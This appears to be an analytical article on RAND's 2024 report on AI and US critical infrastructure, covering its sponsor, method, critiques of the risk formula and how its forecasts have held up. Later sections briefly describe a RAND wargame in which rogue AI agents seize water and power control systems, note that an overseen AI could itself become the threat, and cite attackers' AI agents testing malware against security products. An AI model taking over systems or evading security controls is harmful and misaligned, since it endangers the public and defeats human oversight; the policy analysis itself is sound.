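# RAND's Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis series on AI and critical infrastructure

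## The report, its authors and its sponsor

*Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis: Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure* is a 22-page report by Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy. The RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, published it in April 2024. Gerstein and Leidy wrote it for the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), which RAND runs for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The report is part of a series on how emerging technologies could affect the department's missions. "Critical infrastructure" means systems such as power, water, transport and finance, whose loss would seriously harm the country.

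The report looks ten years ahead, to about 2034. Gerstein and Leidy asked how available AI applications for critical infrastructure would be over that period; how five underlying factors, including scientific maturity, demand and regulation, would change; and what risks AI was likely to present, in scenarios that combine a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence. NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), a summary by a US standards body to which RAND belongs, lists the questions in that order. The order makes sense because assessing risk requires first assessing availability. A technology that few people can obtain or operate poses a limited danger for the time being.

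The research team also had the broader task of developing a method for assessing any emerging technology in a homeland security setting. The AI report is one application of that method.

### Critical infrastructure and the agencies responsible for it

In the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), pairs this definition with a newer test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. CISA proposed the test after Congress asked, in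 the 2021 defense authorization act, for a way to decide which sectors should count. As ARI describes the test, a sector must be a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks with a common function, and its disruption must be debilitating.

Both definitions identify critical infrastructure by the consequences of losing it. A hydroelectric dam and a payment network are very different machines, but both qualify because of what would happen if they stopped working. By definition, then, a bad enough failure would cause great harm, which partly settles the question of severity for a study of AI risk. The open questions are how likely such a failure is and whether AI makes it more or less likely.

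US policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, transportation, financial services, health care, communications, and food and agriculture. In late 2024, DHS issued guidance on the safe use of AI that addressed all 16, according to the trade-press article *AI Friend or Foe to Critical Infrastructure Threats*.

Private companies own and operate much of this infrastructure. A power company or a bank decides, within its regulators' rules, whether to use an AI system in its control room or fraud department, and DHS often has no power to overrule it. The federal government therefore relies largely on sector risk management agencies, which work with the owners and operators in their sectors on the risks they face. The Department of Energy does this for energy, the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA does so for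 several other sectors.

These agencies already had their own instructions on AI when the RAND report appeared. A 2023 executive order required each to assess the risks of AI use in its sector, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an October 2024 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. While the government collected assessments by sector, Gerstein and Leidy covered critical infrastructure as a whole in 22 pages. A short general study can identify what the sectors share, but it has little room for the differences between a water plant and a stock exchange, which have different equipment, different rules and very different security budgets.

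HSOAC has divided infrastructure more finely in other work. RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes a study of climate risk for CISA that started from "national critical functions", such as supplying water or providing public safety. CISA recognizes 55 of these functions, and the researchers first assessed 27 of them individually. They highlighted cascading risk, in which the failure of one function brings down others, especially those that need electricity. The same dependence matters for AI, because a fault in software that balances a power grid would spread beyond the energy sector.

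### HSOAC, RAND and DHS

HSOAC is a federally funded research and development center, a type of center that a government agency pays for and an outside organization runs. The arrangement is meant to give the agency a standing group of analysts who know its work well but are not its employees. RAND managed four such centers in 2023, one for DHS and three for the Department of Defense, according to Senate testimony by RAND's president (Matheny, 2023).

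DHS established the center under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which authorizes the secretary of homeland security to set up such research centers, acting through the under secretary who heads the Science and Technology Directorate (DHS S&T), the department's research arm. RAND holds the contract and runs HSOAC from its Homeland Security Research Division, which also works for other clients, according to RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center*. The same person heads both the division and HSOAC. Jack Riley signed the 2022–2023 annual report as vice president for the division and director of HSOAC, and RAND's *Eric Landree*, a staff biography, lists Landree as holding both posts in an acting capacity.

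HSOAC does its work as separate tasks agreed with DHS, and many parts of the department fund them. Funding totaled about $86 million in fiscal year 2023, based on figures in RAND's annual report. The Federal Emergency Management Agency provided $37.1 million, DHS S&T $22.2 million and CISA $5.3 million. Only $2.6 million went to work under the mission of securing cyberspace.

It is less clear which of these offices commissioned the AI report. The annual report lists a continuing project on the risks of emerging technologies. The project built on an earlier effort to identify and rank such risks, and would inform DHS about research opportunities and investments that might reduce them. That description fits the series, but the entry does not list a sponsor. DHS S&T is the most likely sponsor because it is responsible for research and development. It also sponsored RAND's *Institutional Risk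 Analysis Maturity at the U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a paper from the Management, Technology, and Capabilities Program, which RAND also lists for the AI report. This evidence is circumstantial, and CISA, which has an obvious interest in the subject, also commissions work from HSOAC.

The report's forecasts and judgments about AI are Gerstein and Leidy's, and DHS sponsorship does not make them department policy. RAND states in the annual report that its contents do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. It includes a similar notice in a later volume in the series, Gerstein's *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (2025), and adds that all RAND research reports go through peer review.

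DHS sometimes acts on the center's advice. After HSOAC studied why crews disliked being assigned to Coast Guard ships still awaiting full certification, the Coast Guard introduced an incentive payment for those crews. RAND chose this example for an annual report meant to show the center at its best, so it doesn't show how often DHS follows the advice.

HSOAC's independence is harder to judge. RAND describes the center as objective and nonpartisan, and promises findings that a sponsor may not want to hear. It also describes a "long-term strategic partnership" based on trust and frequent meetings with DHS staff at every level. This closeness gives analysts access and a sense of what the department can use. It also leaves the center dependent on DHS for most of its work, which may make it slow to conclude that the department has the wrong priorities. Peer review and open publication offer some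 protection, because outsiders can check the reasoning.

### The authors

Gerstein served in DHS S&T from August 2011 to December 2014, as deputy under secretary and as acting under secretary, and then joined RAND, according to *Dan Gerstein*, American University's profile for his adjunct teaching post. He managed the directorate's $1 billion budget and led work across the department on big data, cybersecurity and biodefense, according to *Daniel M. Gerstein* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), where he is board secretary. Before joining DHS, he had a career in the US Army. He graduated from West Point and has a master's degree in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, and a doctorate in biodefense.

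More than nine years before the report, the lead author held, in an acting capacity, the office through which DHS establishes centers such as HSOAC. That experience is an obvious qualification for telling DHS what a technology means for its missions. It may also incline an author toward questions typical of a research directorate, such as those about maturity, investment and timing.

Leidy co-authored both the AI report and the series' 2024 report on synthetic pandemics with Gerstein. Gerstein continued working on AI and infrastructure after April 2024 and is listed as an author on the CSET workshop report that followed six months later.

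### The companion reports

The volumes in the series share a main title but have different subtitles. In *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, the volume on synthetic pandemics, Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy (2024) assessed the risk that someone could cause a pandemic with an engineered virus. Their main conclusion was that, over ten years, "[m]ore potential terrorist actors will have access to synthetic biology knowledge and capabilities." The sentence appears in The Sociable's *Advances in biotech increase potential for synthetic pandemics, bioterror attacks* (2024), a commentary whose speculation about RAND's motives deserves no weight. Wider access does not mean that everyone who gains it could cause a pandemic, because a person with the knowledge and equipment can still fail to make a virus that spreads.

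The other 2024 companion volume covers intelligent swarms, which are drones that fly in coordinated groups. The researchers examined availability and risk over three periods: the next three years, three to five years, and five to ten years. They judged drones, singly and in swarms, to be a current and growing threat, after drones had spread to a wide variety of uses over 25 years. The volume's subject is close to that of the AI report because infrastructure sites are possible targets for drones. HSOAC had already studied the risk that small drones pose to such sites, using an approach its researchers first developed for port security.

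The series continued in 2025 with a report by Gerstein alone on crimes against children in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that users enter through immersive equipment. Gerstein expected the technologies to become cheaper, more capable and easier to obtain, with few legal or regulatory obstacles, and the potential for exploiting children to grow accordingly. He called the timelines for the metaverse's expansion speculative. He also found it impossible to say what share of existing crimes against children occurred in the metaverse rather than on ordinary online platforms.

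All three companion reports conclude that as the technology spreads, more people can misuse it and the danger rises. That is plausible in each case, but a method that begins with availability will tend to produce this result for almost any digital or biological technology, because most of them get cheaper. The useful information is how fast the change comes and whether defenses improve at the same rate.

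At about the same time, HSOAC was also helping with an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over 30 years, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires DHS and its emergency management agency to coordinate. The hazards listed in RAND's annual report include nuclear war, supervolcanoes, and intentional or accidental threats from the development and use of AI. Gerstein and Leidy had a much narrower brief, which covered only infrastructure over 10 years.

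### AI as a tool of operators and of attackers

The companion reports are mainly about hostile or criminal uses of a technology. AI in critical infrastructure is more complicated because the people who defend the infrastructure also want the technology. The NISO summary distinguishes between use by operators and use by adversaries. Operators may use AI to monitor and control infrastructure, for instance to forecast demand on a power grid or spot a failing pump from its sensor readings. Adversaries may use it against infrastructure, for instance to search a plant's software for flaws or write messages that trick staff into handing over passwords.

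The two differ in who uses the AI, and operators' use also carries risks. The CSET report lists better business operations and better detection of cyber threats among the reasons for operators to adopt AI, but warns that the AI systems will introduce new threats. An intruder without AI could feed false data to a model that a utility relies on, and the model could also make a serious mistake on its own.

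AI adds to an existing danger from attackers. In February 2024, two months before the RAND report, American agencies and foreign partners issued an advisory warning that hackers sponsored by China were trying to position themselves inside infrastructure networks for a future crisis. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cited the advisory that December, and had also reported that advances in AI could make cyberattacks more effective. AI would increase the danger from attackers already at work even if it only reduced the skill or time they need.

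According to RAND's catalogue entry, the report assesses the risks that AI-enabled infrastructure will face, and Gerstein and Leidy drew on the literature on smart cities, which run services such as traffic, energy and waste collection with networked sensors, data and AI. That literature was probably more useful for learning what operators might install and where it could fail than for judging what a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group will be able to do with AI. It was probably also less useful for sectors such as chemicals and defense manufacturing, which are not city services.

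The government also has different powers over the two uses. A sector risk management agency can urge a water company to test an AI system before giving it control of the pumps, and a regulator may be able to require the test. Neither has similar influence over an intruder abroad, who will use whatever AI is available.

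## How RAND assesses an emerging technology

Gerstein and Leidy assessed availability and then risk. The drone volume in Gerstein's series covers the same two subjects, so DHS can ask similar questions about very different technologies.

### Technology availability

Five factors determine a technology's availability. Science and technology maturity is the state of the underlying knowledge: whether the technology works in a laboratory, in a trial or in daily service. Because an AI system combines several technologies, Gerstein and Leidy tied its maturity to progress in fields such as semiconductors and machine learning. Use case, demand and market forces cover whether anyone has a use for the technology and will pay for it. Resources are the money, skilled people, computing power and data needed to build and run it. Policy, legal, ethical and regulatory impediments slow or forbid its use.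 Accessibility refers to who can obtain and operate it.

A technology can be advanced on one factor and held back by another. The physics of nuclear weapons has been mature since the 1940s, but governments control the materials tightly and few states have the weapons. Fusion power has eager customers, but the science is immature. An analyst therefore has to decide how much each factor counts. NISO's summary of the AI report gives no weights, scores or rating scale, and its forecasts use words such as "likely" and "very likely".

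The drone volume uses three periods, while RAND's questions for the AI report cover the ten years as a single period. Shorter periods suit a department that must decide what to buy next year and what to research for later, whereas a single period does little to distinguish a danger that arrives in 2026 from one that arrives in 2033. The single period still has some merit for AI, because few forecasters of AI have shown the precision needed to separate the fourth year from the sixth.

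### Smart cities as evidence

RAND mentions smart-city literature as a source for the AI report. This was a sensible choice because smart-city projects bring AI into several services at once, which gives an early picture of how the systems might depend on each other.

*How Congress and the Biden Administration Could Jumpstart Smart Cities With AI* (2021), from the US technology policy institute ITIF, is representative of this literature, though Gerstein and Leidy may not have used it. It covers AI in transport systems, buildings, electric grids and city operations, the obstacles cities face, and what national governments do to help. It also presents an "AI maturity model", which rates how far a city has adopted AI. This differs from RAND's maturity factor, which concerns the science, since a city can be slow to adopt a technology that has worked for years.

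The ITIF report favors adoption and focuses on lower energy use and emissions as the benefits. Reports like this are good evidence about demand, resources and impediments, so they support RAND's judgments about availability better than those about risk. They also give little attention to remote dams and rural water systems, some of which run on old equipment with very small staffs.

### An illustration: forecasting demand on a power grid

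The following example is an illustration and does not come from RAND. Its numbers are invented.

Suppose an electric utility is considering an AI system to predict how much power its customers will use in each hour of the next day. Operators must match supply to demand continuously, so they schedule power plants according to the forecast and pay for spare capacity in case it is wrong.

The science is mature, since utilities have forecast demand with statistical models for decades and machine learning extends that work. Market demand is strong because more accurate forecasts let utilities pay for less spare capacity. The main resource is several years of meter and weather records, which a large utility has but a small cooperative may lack. Privacy rules may restrict the use of household meter data, and a regulator may want proof that staff can override the system. Accessibility is good if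 vendors sell the forecast as a service. An analyst would probably conclude that systems that inform human operators' decisions will be widely available within a few years. Systems that start and stop power plants automatically would face harder questions about maturity and regulation, and would come later.

The analyst then turns to risk. A common formula multiplies the three parts of a scenario:

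risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the chance that someone seriously tries to disrupt the utility in a given year, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss per year.

| Case | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility has no AI | 10% | 20% | $50 million | $1.0 million |
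| The utility adopts AI | 10% | 30% | $30 million | $0.9 million |
| Attackers use AI as well | 15% | 30% | $30 million | $1.35 million |

The new system needs data feeds and outside connections, which give an intruder more ways in, so vulnerability rises. Better forecasts also help operators find spare power and restore service sooner, so the consequence falls. On these numbers, adoption lowers the risk slightly. In the last row, the utility's system is the same, but attackers also have AI and make more attempts, so the risk ends up higher than at the start.

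The result is also sensitive to small changes in the vulnerability estimate. If vulnerability after adoption were 35% instead of 30%, the expected loss in the second row would be $1.05 million, and adoption would look like a mistake. Nobody could estimate vulnerability to within five percentage points for a system the utility has not yet installed.

Gerstein and Leidy use the three terms to build scenarios. Neither RAND's catalogue entry nor the NISO summary mentions multiplying them or supplies the probabilities that the calculation would need. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) does adopt the formula as a working model for AI. It argues that AI may affect all three terms at once by strengthening malicious actors, making systems more complex and opaque, and shortening the time available to respond. It adds that with a very powerful AI system, the line between threat and vulnerability may blur,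 because weak oversight could allow the system itself to become the threat.

### Objections to the formula

The formula has long been used to study natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is the frequency of high water, which engineers estimate from river records. The vulnerability is the chance that the high water causes a levee to fail, and the consequence is the damage on the flood plain. The council judged DHS's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art.

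Attackers, unlike floods, can study defenses in advance, and the main objections to the formula follow from that. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula ignores correlations among its terms. To illustrate with another invented example, suppose Utility A has a 50% chance of running software with a publicly known flaw. If it has the flaw, the chance of an attack is 10% and the chance that the attack succeeds is 90%. If not, the figures are 2% and 10%. An analyst who multiplies the averages, 6% and 50%, gets a 3% chance of a successful attack. The correct figure is 4.6%, the average of 9% with the flaw and 0.2% without it. Utility B has a steady 7% chance of attack and a 50% chance that it succeeds, or 3.5% overall, so the formula wrongly ranks B as more dangerous than A.

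In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) defended this style of argument against the complaint that toy examples prove little about real terrorism, replying that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often DHS's actual rankings are in the wrong order.

Cox also objected that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. Two substations may back each other up, so that losing one does little harm but losing both blacks out a city. Scoring each substation separately would leave out the risk of that blackout. A high score is also not enough to decide where to spend money, since the most dangerous site may be one that no affordable measure would improve.

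The hardest problem is that attackers adapt. If a utility secures its forecasting system, an intruder may go after the company that supplies the weather data. Cox recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that leaves the best outcome. Brown and Cox argued that an estimate of where an attacker will strike can be worse than a random guess if the attacker learns of it and goes elsewhere.

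The National Research Council similarly found the product of the three terms inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because choices about one term affect the others. Analysts can in principle handle this dependence by estimating each probability conditionally, for instance the chance of success given a particular kind of attack, but the council thought this method was too simple to represent the feedbacks between the terms.

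The council also found problems with how DHS used numbers. In one demonstration with made-up data, a set of security measures in Chicago raised a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, and DHS presented the change as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability." The council pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, their order could be reversed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant in its grant formula, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. Vulnerability therefore had no effect on the result, and population became a rough substitute for risk.

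These objections apply most strongly to hostile uses of AI. The formula is more reliable when a utility's own model makes a bad forecast, because no adversary chooses when that happens. Even then, someone must have recorded enough failures to estimate the odds.

### The case for a qualitative screen

The National Research Council rejected the multiplication but kept the three terms, which it considered a suitable way to break a risk into parts and organize information. Gerstein and Leidy use them the same way. An analyst who has to name an attacker, a weakness and a result will notice when one of them is missing. An engineer can more easily investigate a scenario in which an intruder feeds false sensor readings to a treatment plant than a general claim that AI could endanger the water supply.

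The council criticized a DHS tool for needless complexity and false precision but still saw this benefit in it. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used the tool to examine the threat of a bomb at one of its sites, and much of the value came from making people look at the problem in order. A blast simulation showed that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had expected. Managers then compared combinations of reinforcement and security and chose one they could afford.

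A simple method also fits the state of the field. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a US research group, reported in 2023 that there was no widely agreed field of critical technology assessment, so Gerstein and Leidy had no standard procedure to follow. They also could not have borrowed good estimates from the agencies that know each sector best, since GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that none of those agencies' AI assessments were complete. The National Research Council had already described modeling new threats as a large unsolved question, because experts must judge things they have not yet observed.

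Verbal risk categories can mislead as badly as falsely precise numbers. Two readers can take "likely" to mean quite different probabilities. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* discusses Cox's finding that risk matrices, which sort hazards into boxes by frequency and severity, can perform worse than random choice when the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe. Infrastructure often fits that pattern because local outages are common and regional blackouts are rare.

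A qualitative screen is therefore useful for deciding which scenarios deserve closer study. It is a poor basis for dividing a budget among them.

### RAND's other methods

RAND had earlier built a broader method for DHS, which asked in 2016 for a national assessment of threats and natural hazards to inform its strategic planning. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) presents the result. The assessment was meant to identify the greatest risks to homeland security and help DHS set priorities among its missions, which requires describing a hurricane and a terrorist attack in consistent terms. RAND also wanted the procedure to be repeatable and transparent, in response to GAO's criticism of the department's 2010 and 2014 strategic reviews. The summary sheets on individual hazards are in a companion volume that is not available to the public, so outsiders can examine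 the procedure more easily than its results.

The emerging-technology series instead starts with one technology and examines the harm it might do. This approach can reveal dangers too new to appear on a list of established hazards, but it is less useful to DHS for deciding whether AI deserves more attention than floods.

A later RAND method focuses on how technology changes what attackers can do. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments, to rate the current and near-term maturity of eight life sciences technologies. They then assessed how those technologies might make it easier for groups to make biological weapons. The method links technologies to the stages of an attacker's work, so readers can see which technologies matter most. Del Castello and Willis recommend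 consulting a wider variety of experts in future.

The same approach could suit cyberattacks on infrastructure, where an intruder also has to complete a series of tasks. Brown and Cox criticize expert judgment, citing research in which experts did slightly worse than chance at predicting political and military events. That criticism would apply only partly here, because specialists can observe whether a technology works, even though they have far less evidence about whether a particular group will use it.

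RAND has also used exercises to explore what officials would do if an event occurred, which avoids having to estimate its probability. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on security, and recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI has taken over robots, drones and the control systems of water and power supplies. RAND started the project and paid for it from its own income and gifts.

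The participants first needed to know who was responsible. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that existing capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI had already spread widely. They prioritized analyzing AI and cyber incidents quickly, making infrastructure more resilient, and preparing a detailed plan before a crisis.

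A month later, in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) addressed AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. They accepted that the precise capabilities and timing were unknown, and wrote questions to guide government decisions in areas including diplomacy, law enforcement, finance and military action. They recommended more wargames, wider AI expertise in government, stronger infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defense.

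An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, and four runs of one scenario are a small sample of how officials might behave. But an exercise can expose gaps that an assessment of a technology's availability would miss. For example, Gerstein and Leidy's five factors help DHS estimate when attackers will have a tool, but the players in Robot Insurgency got stuck trying to identify who had used one.

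## What the report found and how its forecasts have fared

Gerstein and Leidy expected AI to spread through society, including critical infrastructure, and to remain narrow in its abilities until about 2034. NISO lists both forecasts among RAND's key findings. prog.world's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, an unofficial digest, adds the researchers' views on attackers, how risks build up and what to do about them. It warrants some caution as a source, because its praise for products of the Russian bank Sber almost certainly did not come from a report for DHS.

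A little over a quarter of the ten-year forecast period has passed. Events can already provide evidence for or against the forecasts, though none has reached its end date.

### Adoption across infrastructure

According to prog.world, Gerstein and Leidy thought AI would become as common as the internet and mobile phones. They expected smart cities to show where AI would be used, in fields such as energy, waste management, health care, transport and disaster management. In 2024, banks were already using AI to detect fraud, and transport companies were using it to predict when vehicles would need maintenance.

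By December 2026, AI was becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They argue that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle to contain. Robert Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, similarly finds that AI is arriving at industrial sites faster than security monitoring. Lee heads Dragos, which sells industrial security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the gap.

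The forecast has been right so far, but it was an easy one because "likely" and "broadly" set no threshold. A water company that drafts letters with a chatbot would count as an adopter, and so would one that lets AI control its pumps, though they face very different dangers. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a faulty model at a bank, which might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a faulty control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water.

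Many current uses fall between those extremes. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support as uses of AI in infrastructure. In all three, a person can still make the final decision. A more useful forecast would have estimated when operators would give that decision to the software, and in which sectors.

### Dependence on other technologies

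Gerstein and Leidy treated AI as a combination of technologies that advance at different speeds. NISO's list covers high-performance computing, advanced chip development and manufacturing, robotics, machine learning, natural language processing (software that handles human language), and the ability to collect and protect important data.

A system for inspecting water mains, for example, might need a model that recognizes corrosion, a chip small enough to fit on a robot, a robot that can crawl through a pipe, and thousands of pictures of damaged metal. If the robot can't get through the pipe, a better model will not help. An analyst who wants to know when an application will be ready should therefore look for the component that will take longest to develop.

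The argument is partly circular, because machine learning and language processing are themselves branches of AI. It is more informative about chips, data and robots, although developers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one input with another, for instance by finding an algorithm that does the same work on fewer chips.

The evidence on computing since then is mixed. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according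 to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a company may want far more chips than it can get and still make faster progress every year.

Slow progress in robotics would delay automated repairs to pipes and power lines, but it would not delay an intruder who uses AI to write malicious code. The dependency argument therefore applies better to operators' physical uses of AI than to cyberattacks.

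Data raises legal as well as technical problems. Authors and artists object that AI developers use their work without payment, and Gerstein and Leidy thought developers might respond by leaving out protected material that would have improved their models. For a utility, the scarcer data is probably its own fault records and sensor readings, which it has good security reasons not to share.

NISO's list does not include electricity or water. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI data centers need both, along with telecommunications to carry their data, so AI and infrastructure depend on each other. A blackout could shut down the AI service that grid operators were using to restore power. For DHS, this mutual dependence may matter more than the supply of any single component.

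### The forecast that AI would still be narrow

The report sorts AI into three categories. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), or "weak" AI, performs only particular tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have the general abilities of a human mind, and artificial superintelligence would exceed them. Gerstein and Leidy placed the AI of 2024 in the narrow category, though they noted claims that a few applications showed early AGI. They judged that AI would "very likely" still be only ANI at the end of the ten years.

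US intelligence analysts use "very likely" for probabilities of about 80% to 95%. If Gerstein and Leidy meant something similar, they gave AGI at most a 20% chance of arriving by about 2034.

METR's measurements suggest that this was too confident. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, with over five years of RAND's forecast period remaining.

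That calculation extends a trend and is not a prediction. The tasks are largely software problems with answers a computer can check, and a 50% success rate would be useless for controlling a dam. Models are weaker where quality is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell which answers are correct. If models' judgment continues to lag, AI in 2034 might outperform most engineers at programming and still fall short of AGI.

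*'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI well before then, within two to three years. He requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive Einstein's general theory of relativity. Hardly any human could pass that test, so a system might match most people at most mental work and still fail it.

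Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because their definitions differ. Jason Lee (2026) compares several in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary. The expert panel LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel's median forecast is 2050. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it, and Lee objects that this leaves no clear way to score the prediction.

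Gerstein and Leidy's forecast has the same weakness. Neither NISO nor prog.world gives a test for when AI stops being narrow, so a defender of the forecast could always point to something AI still does badly. One general-purpose model can now write software, summarize a contract and explain a medical scan, so the phrase "particular tasks" is already hard to apply.

Hassabis has an interest in DeepMind's success, so it is reasonable to discount his forecast, though the recent record suggests only a modest discount. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that AI experts and professional-level forecasters had mostly underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of up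 to three gives a latest date between 2032 and 2035. This is only a rough guide because the factor comes from much shorter forecasts, but most of the resulting range falls within RAND's ten years.

LEAP's median of 2050 is the best support for Gerstein and Leidy, but it is limited support. It implies that the chance of AGI by 2034 is below 50%, which is far from showing that it is below 20%. Their forecast may still prove correct, especially under a demanding definition of AGI, but "very likely" is no longer a reasonable description of the odds. RAND has since broadened its planning, and a July 2026 paper on resilience considers both AGI and superintelligence.

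For infrastructure, whether a system counts as artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) also matters less than what it can do without supervision. An AI agent that can break into a network in several steps is dangerous to a power company even if its other abilities are narrow. DHS would be wrong to take a forecast of "still only ANI" to mean that AI in 2034 will resemble AI in 2024.

### Attackers and defenders

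Gerstein and Leidy expected the same capabilities to help both sides. Defenders could sort through far more warning signs than human analysts can read, while attackers could explore networks and produce new versions of malicious software that antivirus programs would miss.

In November 2026, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* reached much the same conclusion with better evidence. GAO reviewed literature, interviewed specialists and held a multiday meeting of experts. It found that AI had made attacks faster, larger and more precise, and described an emerging use of AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

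GAO gives two cases from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill mounted a widespread attack using several commercial AI services, and reportedly used stolen passwords to compromise several devices. In June, investigators found that attackers had built a malware laboratory in which AI agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tested them against different security products and reported the results.

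The February case supports the RAND series' usual argument that easier access brings in more attackers. It also shows how much ordinary security still matters, because the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports experts' view that familiar security measures can largely control the risks from language models. The June case fits that view less well, because the attackers were using AI to get past those measures.

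Defenders use AI to analyze network traffic and find flaws in source code, but GAO found that they have trouble testing these tools. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defense. The tools also cost money, require scarce skills and can create new openings for intruders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that advances in AI will probably favor attackers in the near term, because AI shortens key stages of an attack and makes sophisticated flaws easier to exploit.

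There is less evidence of actual disruption to infrastructure. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report, states that attackers are already using AI to target industrial controllers, the devices that operate pumps, valves and breakers. However, attackers can target a controller without managing to shut down a plant.

A forecasting question gives a more exact test. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. The question opened on December 19, 2025, and a "yes" required three things:

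- The attackers had to make substantial use of AI. AI-written phishing messages were enough, if credible reports described the attack as AI-enabled or used a similar term.
- A government, a major security company or a comparable body had to attribute the attack to a state or a state-linked group.
- The attack had to cause measurable disruption in one of the 19 individual countries in the G20. An outage of two hours or losses above $1 million would qualify.

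Purely criminal attacks, blocked attacks and espionage that left operations running did not count. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The final crowd estimate was 4%, and the question resolved as "no".

The result is reassuring because the bar for both AI use and disruption was low. The 4% was the last estimate before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack, so it does not show how dangerous the period looked in December. The question also depended on public reporting. The answer would still have been "no" if nobody had noticed the AI's role in an attack, or if investigators had taken a year to attribute the attack.

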